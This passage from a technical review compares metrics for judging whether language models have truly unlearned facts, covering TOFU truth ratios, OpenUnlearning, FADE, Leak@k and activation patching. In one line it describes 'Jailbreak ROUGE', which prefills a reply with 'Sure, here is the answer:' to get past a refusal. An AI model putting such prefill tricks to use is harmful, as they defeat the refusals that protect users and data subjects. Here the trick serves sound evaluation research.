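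CKA keeps the answer fixed and changes the rest of the sentence, whereas TOFU does the reverse. Dong and colleagues designed CKA this way to cancel the effect of words that often occur together. T5's top guess was "Hindu" both for the religion Adi Shankara was affiliated with and for the religion he was against. The CKA score was 0.98, so the correct guess did not count as knowledge. Conversely, the Czech Republic was not among the model's top three guesses for a country that borders Germany, but its score of 4.45 did count as knowledge. A truth ratio does not cancel the effect of common words, because its true and false answers contain different words. Averaging over five wrong answers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

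TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) shows another way the premise can fail. It is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Its multiple-choice version scores a model by the share of the listed answers' total probability that falls on the true ones. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) calls this score MC2, to distinguish it from MC1, which records only whether the single true option is the most probable.

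None of the models in the 2021 experiments did significantly better than random guessing, and larger ones tended to do worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the training text better, including its misconceptions. A model that has learned the truth can therefore still assign a higher probability to a falsehood because people often repeat it. TOFU largely avoids this problem because no misconceptions about its invented authors were in circulation, but the problem can arise when models unlearn real facts.

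### How OpenUnlearning tests a metric

Carlini, Dong and their colleagues had reasons to think that a preference for the truth indicates knowledge. Dorna and colleagues tested this for the truth ratio and eleven other metrics by building models whose training history they knew. They call a metric faithful if models trained on the target facts score higher on it than models that were not, so they rearranged the truth ratio to make a higher value mean more knowledge.

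The target facts were TOFU's 10% forget set, and the model was Llama-3.2 1B. The researchers trained 30 models with the facts and 30 without. All of them also trained on the retain set, so they differed only in what was added to it:

| Pool | Added training data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| With the facts | The original question-answer pairs | 10 |
| With the facts | The same questions with paraphrased answers | 10 |
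| With the facts | Biographies containing the same facts | 10 |
| Without the facts | Nothing | 10 |
| Without the facts | The same questions with wrong answers | 10 |
| Without the facts | Biographies of random celebrities | 10 |

Each group of ten models comes from training at five learning rates and saving one copy after five epochs and another after ten. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the paraphrases and wrong answers for training, which are separate from the ones TOFU uses for scoring. Google's Gemini turned each author's 20 question-answer pairs into a Wikipedia-style biography.

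The models were trained on varied data, which makes it harder for a metric to do well just by detecting the format of the answers. Some models learned the facts from biographies and never saw TOFU's wording of the answers. Others were trained on wrong answers, so they learned the format but none of the facts.

Faithfulness is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The truth ratio's faithfulness is 0.95, so it correctly orders about 855 of the 900 possible pairs of one model from each pool.

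The table gives results for all twelve metrics. It includes two robustness scores, for quantisation and relearning, which the robustness section below explains.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
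| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, MinK | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

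Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts as its top choice. Jailbreak ROUGE starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" to get past a refusal. The membership inference metrics use the model's probabilities to estimate whether an example was in the training data.

The best evidence for the contrastive idea is the comparison with paraphrased probability. That metric uses the probability of the paraphrased answer by itself, and its faithfulness is only 0.71. The truth ratio sets the same kind of answer against wrong ones and reaches 0.95. The contrast therefore seems to do most of the work, since rewording the answer did not help on its own. (The original wording scores 0.82.)

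The truth ratio's lead over the next-best metrics is less certain. With 30 models in each pool, its AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03. The true error may be larger, because this estimate assumes 60 independent models and each training run supplied two. The truth ratio's leads over extraction strength (0.92) and two of the membership inference metrics (0.93) could be due to chance.

### What extraction strength measures

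Extraction strength, the best metric overall, works differently. It asks how much of the recorded answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest exactly:

extraction strength = 1 − k/n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the length of the shortest opening from which the model can finish it. If an answer has ten tokens and the model needs the first four to finish it, the score is 0.6.

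According to *GROM* (2026), which proposes a gradient-free unlearning method, OpenUnlearning's code computes this with teacher forcing, checking where the model's top prediction is the correct next token. This gives the same result as having the model write a continuation from each starting point, because when a continuation matches the answer throughout, the model predicts each token from the same correct tokens that teacher forcing supplies.

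Extraction strength considers only the model's top choice and only one wording. Suppose an unlearned model can recite "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of" but then gives "Romance" a slightly higher probability than the correct "Historical". Its extraction strength will be close to 0, because it cannot finish the sentence until it has seen the first word of the genre. A truth ratio would still reflect that historical fiction was more likely than most of the alternatives. However, extraction strength needs no wrong answers, so nobody has to decide which ones are plausible.

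### Robustness under quantisation and relearning

A metric that separates the two pools might still give a misleading score to a model that has been through unlearning. Dorna and colleagues therefore took roughly 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods, changed them in ways that might bring the facts back, and measured them again. They dropped models that had lost more than 20% of their utility. For each metric, they also dropped models that did not count as unlearned under the threshold that best separated the two pools.

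Quantisation stores a model's weights with less precision, here 4 bits each. It adds no information about the forgotten authors, so a score that jumps afterwards suggests that the facts were there all along. Relearning gives the model one epoch of training on the forget set. Its score should rise, but no faster than that of a retain model, which is seeing the facts for the first time. The two robustness scores are

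Q = min(score before ÷ score after, 1)

R = min(retain model's rise ÷ unlearned model's rise, 1)

These versions come from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026), which reuses the test. The labels for before and after appear to be swapped in the original paper's quantisation formula.

Suppose relearning raises the retain model's score from 0.50 to 0.60 and an unlearned model's from 0.50 to 0.73. R is then 0.10/0.23, or 0.43, the same as the truth ratio's overall result. If every model behaved this way, one epoch of relearning would increase preference for the truth more than twice as much in the unlearned models as in a retain model. The obvious explanation is that the unlearned models still held part of the information and that their scores before relearning were misleading.

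Some of the truth ratio's poor result may also come from unlearning methods that overshoot, leaving the unlearned model with a lower score than the retain model before relearning. If the unlearned model then rises from 0.20 to 0.60 while the retain model rises from 0.50 to 0.60, R is 0.25, although both end at the same score. The filtering keeps such models because it removes only those whose scores are too high to count as unlearned. Reporting the scores before and after relearning alongside R would show how much overshooting contributes.

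The truth ratio did much better under quantisation, at 0.92 compared with 0.60 for raw probability. This is probably because the loss of precision changes the probabilities of true and false answers in similar ways, so the changes cancel out in the ratio.

Robustness matters little without faithfulness, because a metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly stable under quantisation but would contain no information about the model. Paraphrased probability has the highest relearning score, 0.98, but the lowest faithfulness. Dorna and colleagues combine the scores with harmonic means. The truth ratio's robustness scores of 0.92 and 0.43 combine to 0.59, and combining that with its faithfulness gives 0.73. It ranks third, only 0.03 ahead of the metric in eighth place.

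### What the two pools leave out

The main gap in the faithfulness test is that neither pool contains an unlearned model. The models with the facts had no training that discouraged their use, and the others never had the facts. The case that matters most in practice is suppression, where training lowers the probability of the answers without removing the knowledge behind them. An AUC of 0.95 does not show how the truth ratio would classify such a model. Only the robustness tests examine unlearned models, and the truth ratio does badly on relearning.

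The truth ratio is much stronger evidence that a model has kept a fact than that it has forgotten one. If the model gives the true answer a clearly higher probability than false ones, and could not have guessed it, it has almost certainly kept some knowledge of the fact. If the probabilities are similar, the model may have forgotten the fact, or the unlearning method may have changed the probabilities and left the fact recoverable.

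The models trained on wrong answers may also have given the truth ratio an advantage in the test. This is an inference from the test's design, and Dorna and colleagues do not report it. Training on false answers makes them more likely, which lowers a model's relative preference for the truth. It also teaches the sentence patterns that true and false answers share, which would raise the raw probability of the true answer and make the model appear to know the fact. This advantage is limited because the wrong answers used in training were not copied from those used in scoring, though some may name the same genre or city.

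Those ten models make up a third of the pool without the facts, which limits their effect on the overall AUC. Even if the truth ratio separated them perfectly from every model with the facts, it would need an AUC of about 0.925 on the other twenty to reach 0.95 overall. The truth ratio's high faithfulness therefore does not depend on those ten models, but its lead over raw probability might. If raw probability did no better than chance on them, its AUC on the other twenty would be 0.98. Reporting the AUC for each type of training data would show whether the lead depends on them.

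There is a good argument for keeping such models in the test anyway, because a metric of knowledge should distinguish a model that has learned the facts from one that has only learned how the answers are phrased. The wrong-answer models make that distinction harder to draw from raw probability, and researchers invented the contrastive metrics to deal with this difficulty.

### Repeating the test

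Lee and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the same type of model, using two pools of 30 models each, and 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods. The truth ratio's faithfulness was 0.947, almost the same as in the original test. Its relearning score was only 0.234, and the ratio fell from third to ninth among the original twelve metrics.

The two relearning scores are not directly comparable because Lee and colleagues changed the formulas. The original ones penalise a score only for rising too much. A metric such as ROUGE can therefore look robust when quantisation merely damages the model's writing and lowers its score. The new formulas count changes in both directions. For relearning, the score is

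R = 1 − |unlearned model's rise − retain model's rise| ÷ (|unlearned model's rise| + |retain model's rise|)

For the earlier example, with rises of 0.23 and 0.10, the new formula gives 0.61 instead of 0.43. It gives a higher score to a model that recovers too quickly, which makes the truth ratio's 0.234 look worse. If all the models had recovered by the same factor, a score of 0.234 would mean a rise more than seven times the retain model's. But the formula also penalises models that recover more slowly than the retain model or whose scores fall, so fast recovery may not account for the whole result.

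The results were very different for a model that handles both images and text. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to thirteen metrics, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and a privacy benchmark called MLLMU-Bench. The truth ratio was one of the most robust metrics, scoring 0.999 under quantisation and 0.992 under relearning, but its faithfulness was only 0.814. Raw probability scored 0.924 for faithfulness, so the simple score outperformed the contrastive one, reversing the earlier result.

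The high relearning score may reflect the setting more than the metric. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the model fine-tuned on all the data filled in 13.5% of the blanks correctly on the forget set, and the retain model filled in 12.5%. If training on the facts changes a model's answers so little, relearning them may not change much either, and a metric will look stable. Still, the faithfulness result is a reason not to treat 0.95 as a fixed property of the truth ratio. That score was measured on small text models that had learned TOFU.

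The most faithful metric in that experiment was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from a retain model, with a score of 0.991. This seems to support the view that the ratios should match a retrained model's, but the comparison gives this metric an advantage, because models that never saw the facts are bound to resemble a retain model, which never saw them either. The metric also requires a retain model, which the knowledge view was supposed to make unnecessary.

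### Looking inside unlearned models

Lee and colleagues also offer a direct way to look for suppressed knowledge. Their method, activation patching, copies a model's internal signals into the original model, which was trained on all the data, while both process the same text. The original model can still use the facts if the signals contain them.

The researchers patch a retain model's signals into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how much the log-probability of the correct fact falls. A large fall marks a layer where the original model has information that the retain model lacks. They then repeat this with the unlearned model. An equally large fall means the information is gone from that layer, while little change means the unlearned model's signals still carry the fact. The score averages the results over the layers, with more weight on those where the retain model caused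 a larger fall. It runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for knowledge erased to the retain model's level.

Some unlearned models had kept nearly everything. One trained to answer "I don't know" averaged 0.076. It scored 0.624 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on names, book titles and other kinds of facts. Another model, trained to prefer "I don't know" to the recorded answer, scored 0.209 on a question whose answer was "historical fiction".

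These cases confirm that common unlearning methods can suppress knowledge without removing it, but they do not establish how often the truth ratio misses this. Lee and colleagues have published the scores of all 150 unlearned models on every metric, so anyone can check for models with a low preference for the true answers and a patching score near 0. In those models, the ratio would indicate forgetting even though the knowledge is still intact.

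## The view that fixed reference answers cannot establish forgetting

A truth ratio uses six sentences per question, one paraphrase and five wrong answers, out of the countless replies a model could give. Cho, Hwang and colleagues argue in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* that no score based on a few prepared answers can show that a model has forgotten something, because the model may treat those answers correctly and still behave wrongly everywhere else. They accept the aim set by Maini and colleagues, an unlearned model that nobody can tell apart from the retain model, but object to how TOFU tests for it.

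### Swapping the reference answer

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU and used gradient ascent to unlearn the 1% forget set. They then calculated forget quality twice, once with the usual paraphrased answers in the truth ratio and once with the original answers from the training data.

| Model | Reference answer | Logarithm of forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Paraphrased | −20.73 |
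| After gradient ascent | Paraphrased | −5.03 |
| After gradient ascent | Original | −31.05 |

The unlearned model seems to have moved most of the way to the retain model when measured on the paraphrased answers, but it is still far away on the original answers. Its replies are consistent with the lower score. When asked about the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents, it still recited word for word the training text saying that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. This is the reverse of the "illusion of forgetting", in which only the reply changes.

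The paper describes these values as base-10 logarithms, which cannot be right for a test on 40 questions. With 40 ratios from each model, the lowest possible p-value is about 1.9 × 10⁻²³, whose base-10 logarithm is −22.7. If the values are natural logarithms, the three p-values are about 1 × 10⁻⁹, 0.0065 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The order is the same in either base, so the argument still holds, but these numbers are not comparable with base-10 scores from other papers.

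A score of −5.03 also fails TOFU's test in either logarithm base, since p is well below 0.05. The experiment therefore shows that an improvement in forget quality can be misleading, but not that a passing score can be. It would also help to know how the model scored on the original answers before unlearning, because −31.05 might itself be an improvement. TOFU avoids the original answers because their probability partly reflects memorised wording. An evaluator who wants to catch recitation can compare the model's replies with the training text.

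Adding more reference answers would make the ratio less dependent on any one of them. Cho and colleagues consider this inadequate because forgotten content can reappear in many wordings, so their metric uses no prepared answers.

### How FADE compares two models

The metric is called FADE, short for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence. For each question, the evaluator

1. samples 100 answers from the retain model and 100 from the unlearned model;
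2. calculates the log-probability of every answer under both models;
3. averages, over the retain model's answers, how much more likely the retain model finds them than the unlearned model does, and does the reverse for the unlearned model's answers;
4. adds the absolute values of the two averages.

In symbols, for a question q and an answer x:

FADE = E(x from retain) [log P_retain(x | q) − log P_unlearned(x | q)] + E(x from unlearned) [log P_unlearned(x | q) − log P_retain(x | q)]

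Each half is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 when the two models are identical and has no upper limit. The absolute values are there because an estimate from a limited sample can be slightly negative, even though the true divergence is never negative.

Suppose an unlearned model behaves exactly like the retain model half the time and recites the forgotten answer the other half. Each of the retain model's guesses is then half as likely under the unlearned model, so the first term of FADE is only log 2, or 0.69. The recitation raises the second term. If the retain model gives the recited answer a probability of 0.0001, that term is 3.9 and the total is 4.6.

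Cho and colleagues trained three retain models with different random seeds and used the FADE between them as the lowest score they could reasonably expect an unlearning method to reach.

### What FADE found on TOFU

The researchers tested five methods on forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%, with three seeds each. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO appeared earlier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a refusal to the recorded answer, and inverted hinge loss (IHL) lowers the probability of each recorded token while raising that of its closest competitor. The researchers ran each method for five epochs and changed only a small set of added weights.

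No method brought FADE close to its value between two retain models. Under NPO and DPO, FADE often levelled off far above that value. Under gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE rose during unlearning, leaving the models further from the retain model than they were at the start.

Forget quality improved considerably on the 1% set, and on the 10% set IHL came close to the best possible forget quality while keeping its model utility. Yet when Cho and colleagues asked an IHL model trained on the 10% set about one of the forgotten authors, it replied "the the the the". This is better evidence for their view than the reference swap, because here forget quality was high. Model utility did not reflect this failure because TOFU measures it on other questions, so a model can write nonsense about the forgotten authors and still have high utility.

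For the question "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?", Cho and colleagues took the ten most likely answers from one retain model, A, and had the other models score them. Four of the ten appear below with their negative log-probabilities, so lower values mean more likely answers. A value of 1.2 is a probability of 30%, and every additional 2.3 divides the probability by ten.

| Model | Videographer | Dermatologist in Taipei | Photographer | Accountant |
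|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain A | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Retain B | 2.8 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Retain C | 6.4 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1856 | 2112 | 1744 | 1608 |
| Gradient difference | 1520 | 1704 | 1400 | 1320 |
| NPO | 25.1 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
| DPO | 14.4 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 13.8 |
| IHL | 181.6 | 208.7 | 167.5 | 156.1 |

The retain models were not trained on the answer, but their guesses are similar. All three give the dermatologist in Taipei a probability of at least 15%. Their probabilities for the videographer differ more, with 30% from A and 0.2% from C. None of the unlearned models gives any of the ten answers a probability above about one in a million.

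The unlearned models' own replies are just as far from the retain model's. The gradient ascent model kept repeating the word "narratives". The NPO model generated irrelevant sentences, such as one about electricians and discipline. The DPO model sometimes generated a statement that its understanding did not cover the subject and sometimes answered that the father was a civil engineer, the answer recorded in TOFU.

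The exact values for the broken models are somewhat suspect. Gradient ascent gave the same reply in all 100 trials, so that reply should have a probability close to 1 and a negative log-probability close to 0, but the paper gives 100.5. All the gradient-ascent and gradient-difference values in the table above are multiples of 8, which suggests low-precision arithmetic, whose rounding errors could add up over a long run of repeated words. The replies clearly show that these models behave differently from a retain model, but differences in FADE between broken models may mean little.

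FADE also works for image generators, and Cho and colleagues found the same pattern there. They tested four methods for making Stable Diffusion unlearn the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. Pairs of retain models differed by 0.27 to 1.92, and the original model differed from a retain model by 84 to 108. After unlearning, the difference from a retain model was 149 to 342. When asked for a Van Gogh, a retain model produced pictures in a consistent but wrong style, whereas the two methods that best fooled a style classifier produced pictures with hardly any style. *TILDE* (2026), a paper on unlearning concepts in image models, has since used FADE as one of its measures.

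### When a refusal is the goal

FADE penalises a model for saying "I don't know". In the earlier example, an unlearned model recited the forgotten answer half the time and scored 4.6. If it said "I don't know" half the time instead, and the retain model gave that answer the same probability of 0.0001, the score would still be 4.6. A developer would consider the first model a failure but might be satisfied with the second.

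Many researchers deliberately train models to refuse. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) supplies a list of "I don't know" replies and adds polite refusals that mention the subject of the question. *R-TOFU* (2025), which adapts the benchmark to models that reason in writing before they answer, compares several ways of training a model to refuse. The best method on the 1% set taught the model to reason towards the conclusion that it didn't know the answer. Its average score was 0.60, against 0.48 for a flat refusal within the reasoning. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in unlearned models, measures how often such models decline to answer, with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure.

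A model has good reason to refuse. A retain model that calls someone's father a respected dermatologist is making up a fact, and if the person is real, an invented biography may do more harm than admitting ignorance. But a refusal can reveal the deletion. If a model guesses freely about every obscure author except Hsiao Yun-Hwa, users can infer that someone had that author removed. Cho and colleagues make this point about the image models, which drop all style only for the forgotten painters.

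The disagreement is about what the reference model should do, and FADE could be used with either answer. A developer who wants refusals could train the retain model to decline questions about people it has no information about, and use it as the reference. An unlearned model would then score well if it refused in the same circumstances, but not if it refused only for the deleted names.

### Small probabilities, noise and cost

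FADE averages logarithms, so events that nobody will ever observe can dominate it. If the retain model in the example gave the refusal a probability of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴, FADE would double from 4.6 to 9.2, even though a user would be very unlikely to see a refusal from the retain model in either case. In the Hsiao Yun-Hwa table, the videographer answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ under NPO and about 10⁻⁸⁰⁶ under gradient ascent. Neither model will ever produce that answer, but gradient ascent looks more than seventy times worse on this sentence.

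This affects how to read the finding that unlearning moved models away from the retain model. A fine-tuned model that outputs in fluent English every fact it was meant to forget can have a lower FADE than one that has collapsed into repeating a word. The higher score does not mean the collapsed model retains more of those facts. A bounded measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed log 2, would limit the influence of tiny probabilities, but it would be worse at distinguishing bad models from much worse ones.

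Sampling noise is easier to fix. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that the usual estimate, which FADE uses for each of its halves, often varies a lot between samples. Their alternative also samples answers, but at each position it calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, whereas the usual method uses only the probabilities of the sampled token. They prove that this estimate never has a higher variance than the usual one. It also cannot be negative, so FADE would no longer need absolute values. Cho and colleagues report little variation with 100 samples per question, except for models that had moved far from the retain model.

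The extra computation is harder to avoid. On the 10% forget set, FADE needs 80,000 generated answers to compare two models, and both models must score each one. Forget quality needs 4,800 scored sentences and no generation. This may be one reason why fixed answers remain in use. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), published a year after FADE, still uses truth ratios to judge closeness to retraining. It calculates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of log R, which measures the size of a difference, as a p-value does not, but depends on the same prepared sentences. On the 5% set, the three methods it compares score 0.268, 0.050 and 0.016, with confidence intervals that partly overlap.

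### Whether a retain model is a fair target

FADE depends on retain models even more than forget quality does, because it needs several to establish its baseline. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* offers a partial solution for Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparisons, using the model from before fine-tuning as the reference instead of a retain model. Training on the retain set also changes a model's scores, so the metric estimates that change from data that neither the earlier model nor the unlearned one has seen, and corrects for it. If the two models differ by only this amount on the forget set, the metric counts the unlearning as nearly complete. The correction addresses the main problem with using an old checkpoint, but it assumes that training on the retain set affects scores on the unseen data and on the forget set in the same way.

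Even with a retain model, requiring an exact match may be too strict. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) trained an image classifier and then removed ten images. Three of their four strict tests rejected the unlearned models every time, but they also rejected models retrained correctly from scratch with a different batch size or half as many steps. Cho and colleagues' baseline allows for different random seeds but not for these changes in training, so it may also be too strict.

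Ribero and colleagues propose testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. This test accepted both retrained classifiers in every run and rejected three of the four unlearning methods. It is lenient, since a model only slightly more than halfway from the original to the retrained model could pass. It would also be of little use for a language model that repeats "narratives", because such a model is far from both reference models and might be slightly closer to either.

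Some unlearning methods cannot reliably reach the target. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO without retain-set training. They compare two linear regression models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Gradient ascent increases the difference between the models at every step, so their predictions on new data diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of them can be close to the retrained model, even though both went through the same unlearning procedure.

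The effect of unlearning also depended on the order of training in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained copies of each model on the same four datasets in four orders and then had them unlearn one dataset. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted replies by 7.9 if the model had learned them first and by 0.18 if it had learned them last. This dependence may partly explain why gradient ascent missed the FADE baseline. It does not explain why gradient difference also missed it, because the impossibility result does not cover methods that also train on retained data.

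### Counting leaks in repeated replies

Other researchers sample replies to look for the forgotten fact itself. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed judging models on many sampled replies because the single most likely one may not show what a model outputs in ordinary use. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, object that this earlier work averages over individual replies and so misses how the risk of a leak grows when someone keeps asking. They measure the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled replies.

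On TOFU, a separate language model checks whether each reply implies the recorded answer and gives it a 1 or a 0. The evaluator samples n = 200 replies, counts the number c that leak the answer, and calculates the chance that a random batch of k replies includes at least one of them:

Leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. If 2 of the 200 replies leak, Leak@1 is 0.01 and Leak@64 is 0.54, so a model that rarely reveals the answer in a single reply is more likely than not to reveal it within 64.

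Reisizadeh and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, sampling from its full distribution:

| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@16 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

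The retain model "leaks" 62% of the answers within 128 replies without having seen them, presumably because many can be guessed. Leaks are therefore poor evidence of remaining knowledge unless they are compared with the retain model's score. Gradient difference and NPO still leak more than the retain model, while BLUR-NPO leaks slightly less.

In each round, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, samples replies from the model, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and unlearns again. They count its near-zero leakage as a success, but it is a large overshoot if the goal is to match the retain model. When a model almost never gives the true answer, even by luck, someone can infer the answer from its absence, as with the one unusually unlikely birthplace in the argument for forget quality. Leak@k and FADE could easily rank such a model in opposite ways, because Leak@k measures whether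 the fact comes out and FADE measures whether the model behaves normally.

Leak@k also depends on the sampling settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which considers only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, drawing more replies barely increased leakage at p = 0.2, even when other settings encouraged variety, but clearly increased it at p = 1. The most revealing of 128 replies from an NPO model gave an author's name incorrectly as Amos Golan at p = 0.2 and correctly as Moshe Ben-David at p = 1. A developer who controls the settings can reasonably test the ones users will have, but if the weights are public, only testing the full distribution is safe. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, reports Leak@64 from 200 samples on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books.

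### What sampled answers leave untested

FADE and Leak@k let the answers vary but keep the questions fixed, so they have a version of the weakness that Cho and colleagues found in forget quality. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes a model with a forget quality of 0.999 on TOFU's 1% set that still gave an author's exact birthplace when the researchers reworded the question. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that checking a model only on the data it was told to unlearn is not enough, since requests based on copyright or safety usually concern more than the exact text. FADE can use any question, so an evaluator could add reworded and related ones, but someone still has to choose them.

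A perfect match in outputs would not establish forgetting either. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's token probabilities on both languages until the KL divergence between the two models was close to zero. FADE, which consists of two such divergences, would presumably have been very low. Yet when they then trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the oracle did. They found the same result in an experiment where a model had to unlearn multiplication and division.

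A newly initialised model trained to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Its outputs were almost the same as those of the bilingual model trained to imitate that oracle, so the difference in learning speed must come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept.

Two other papers look for such traces directly. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much a model's internal signals still reveal about whether a text belonged to the forget set. On TOFU, it finds 0.41 bits in a Llama model whose unlearning counts as successful by forget quality, and almost none in a retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds recoverable traces in models that pass output-based tests, and recommends comparing an unlearned model's internal representations with those of a retrained one.

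## How the formula and the target value change the verdict

Researchers have published at least three formulas under the name "truth ratio", and a model that looks best under one can look worst under another. Researchers also disagree about the target value. Some want the true answer to be as unlikely as possible, some want the model to give true and false answers equal probability, and some want it to match a retain model. Readers therefore can't judge a reported truth ratio of 0.6 without knowing both the formula and the target.

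### Three formulas under one name

Let C be the length-normalised probability of the paraphrased correct answer, and W the average length-normalised probability of the wrong answers.

| Version | Formula | Possible values | Value when C = W |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's paper | R = W ÷ C | 0 upwards, no limit | 1 |
| TOFU's code, on the forget set | min(R, 1/R) | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| OpenUnlearning | T = C ÷ (C + W) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

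The code's version replaces any ratio above 1 with its reciprocal, so 2.5 becomes 0.4. The resulting score is highest when C and W are equal and falls as either grows relative to the other.

Dorna and colleagues call the folded version "privacy-oriented" and replaced it with T in OpenUnlearning because they wanted to measure how much a model knows. Their formula uses a single wrong answer where W appears here. For any one question, T = 1/(1 + R), so it contains the same information as R, but a higher value means that the model favours the truth. Unlike R, T is symmetric around 0.5. It is 0.67 when the correct answer is twice as likely as the wrong ones and 0.33 when the wrong ones are twice as likely.

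Three made-up models show how much the choice of formula and target value matters. Within each model, the wrong answers are equally likely, so the method of averaging them makes no difference in these examples.

| Model | C | W | R | min(R, 1/R) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Resembles a retain model | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Prefers wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

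An evaluator who wants as much forgetting as possible looks for a high R or a low T, and the third model ranks first on both. Under the folded version, where higher is better, the third model ranks last, behind even the model that knows the facts. If the evaluator instead aims for a particular value, either indifference (C = W) or the retain model's own value, all three formulas rank the second model best and place the third further from the target than the first.

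Folding also makes it impossible to distinguish a model that has not forgotten enough from one that has overshot. If R rises steadily from 0.5 to 2.5 during unlearning, the folded score climbs from 0.5 to 1 and then drops to 0.4. It equals the retain model's 0.75 twice, at R = 0.75 and at R = 1.33, but R itself matches the retain model's value only at 0.75.

R and T always agree about which of two models knows more on a single question, because T falls as R rises. They can disagree when averaged over a forget set. Suppose model A has an R of 0.1 on one question and 4 on another, while model B has an R of 1 on both. A's average R is 2.05, so A seems to have forgotten more. But A's average T is 0.55 and B's is 0.50, so A seems to know more. The question on which A favors the wrong answers dominates its average R because R has no upper limit.

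Forget quality avoids part of this problem because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test depends only on how the two models' ratios are ordered, so R, 1/R and T all give the same D. But folding can change D. If a retain model had R = 0.5 on every question and an unlearned model had R = 2, D would be 1 before folding and 0 afterwards. An evaluator therefore needs to run the test on the unfolded ratios.

### Where TOFU's code departs from its paper

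The differences between the paper by Maini and colleagues and the evaluation script came up in the GitHub discussion *The implementation of Truth Ratio and Probability is different from the definition*. The paper averages the probabilities of the wrong answers, but the script averages their log-probabilities, which amounts to a geometric mean. On the forget set, the script also takes the smaller of the ratio and its reciprocal.

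One participant defended the folding, arguing that if forgetting should leave a model unable to tell the paraphrased answer from the wrong ones, then a ratio above or below 1 should count against the model. The same participant saw little advantage in either kind of average but preferred the arithmetic mean because it is simpler.

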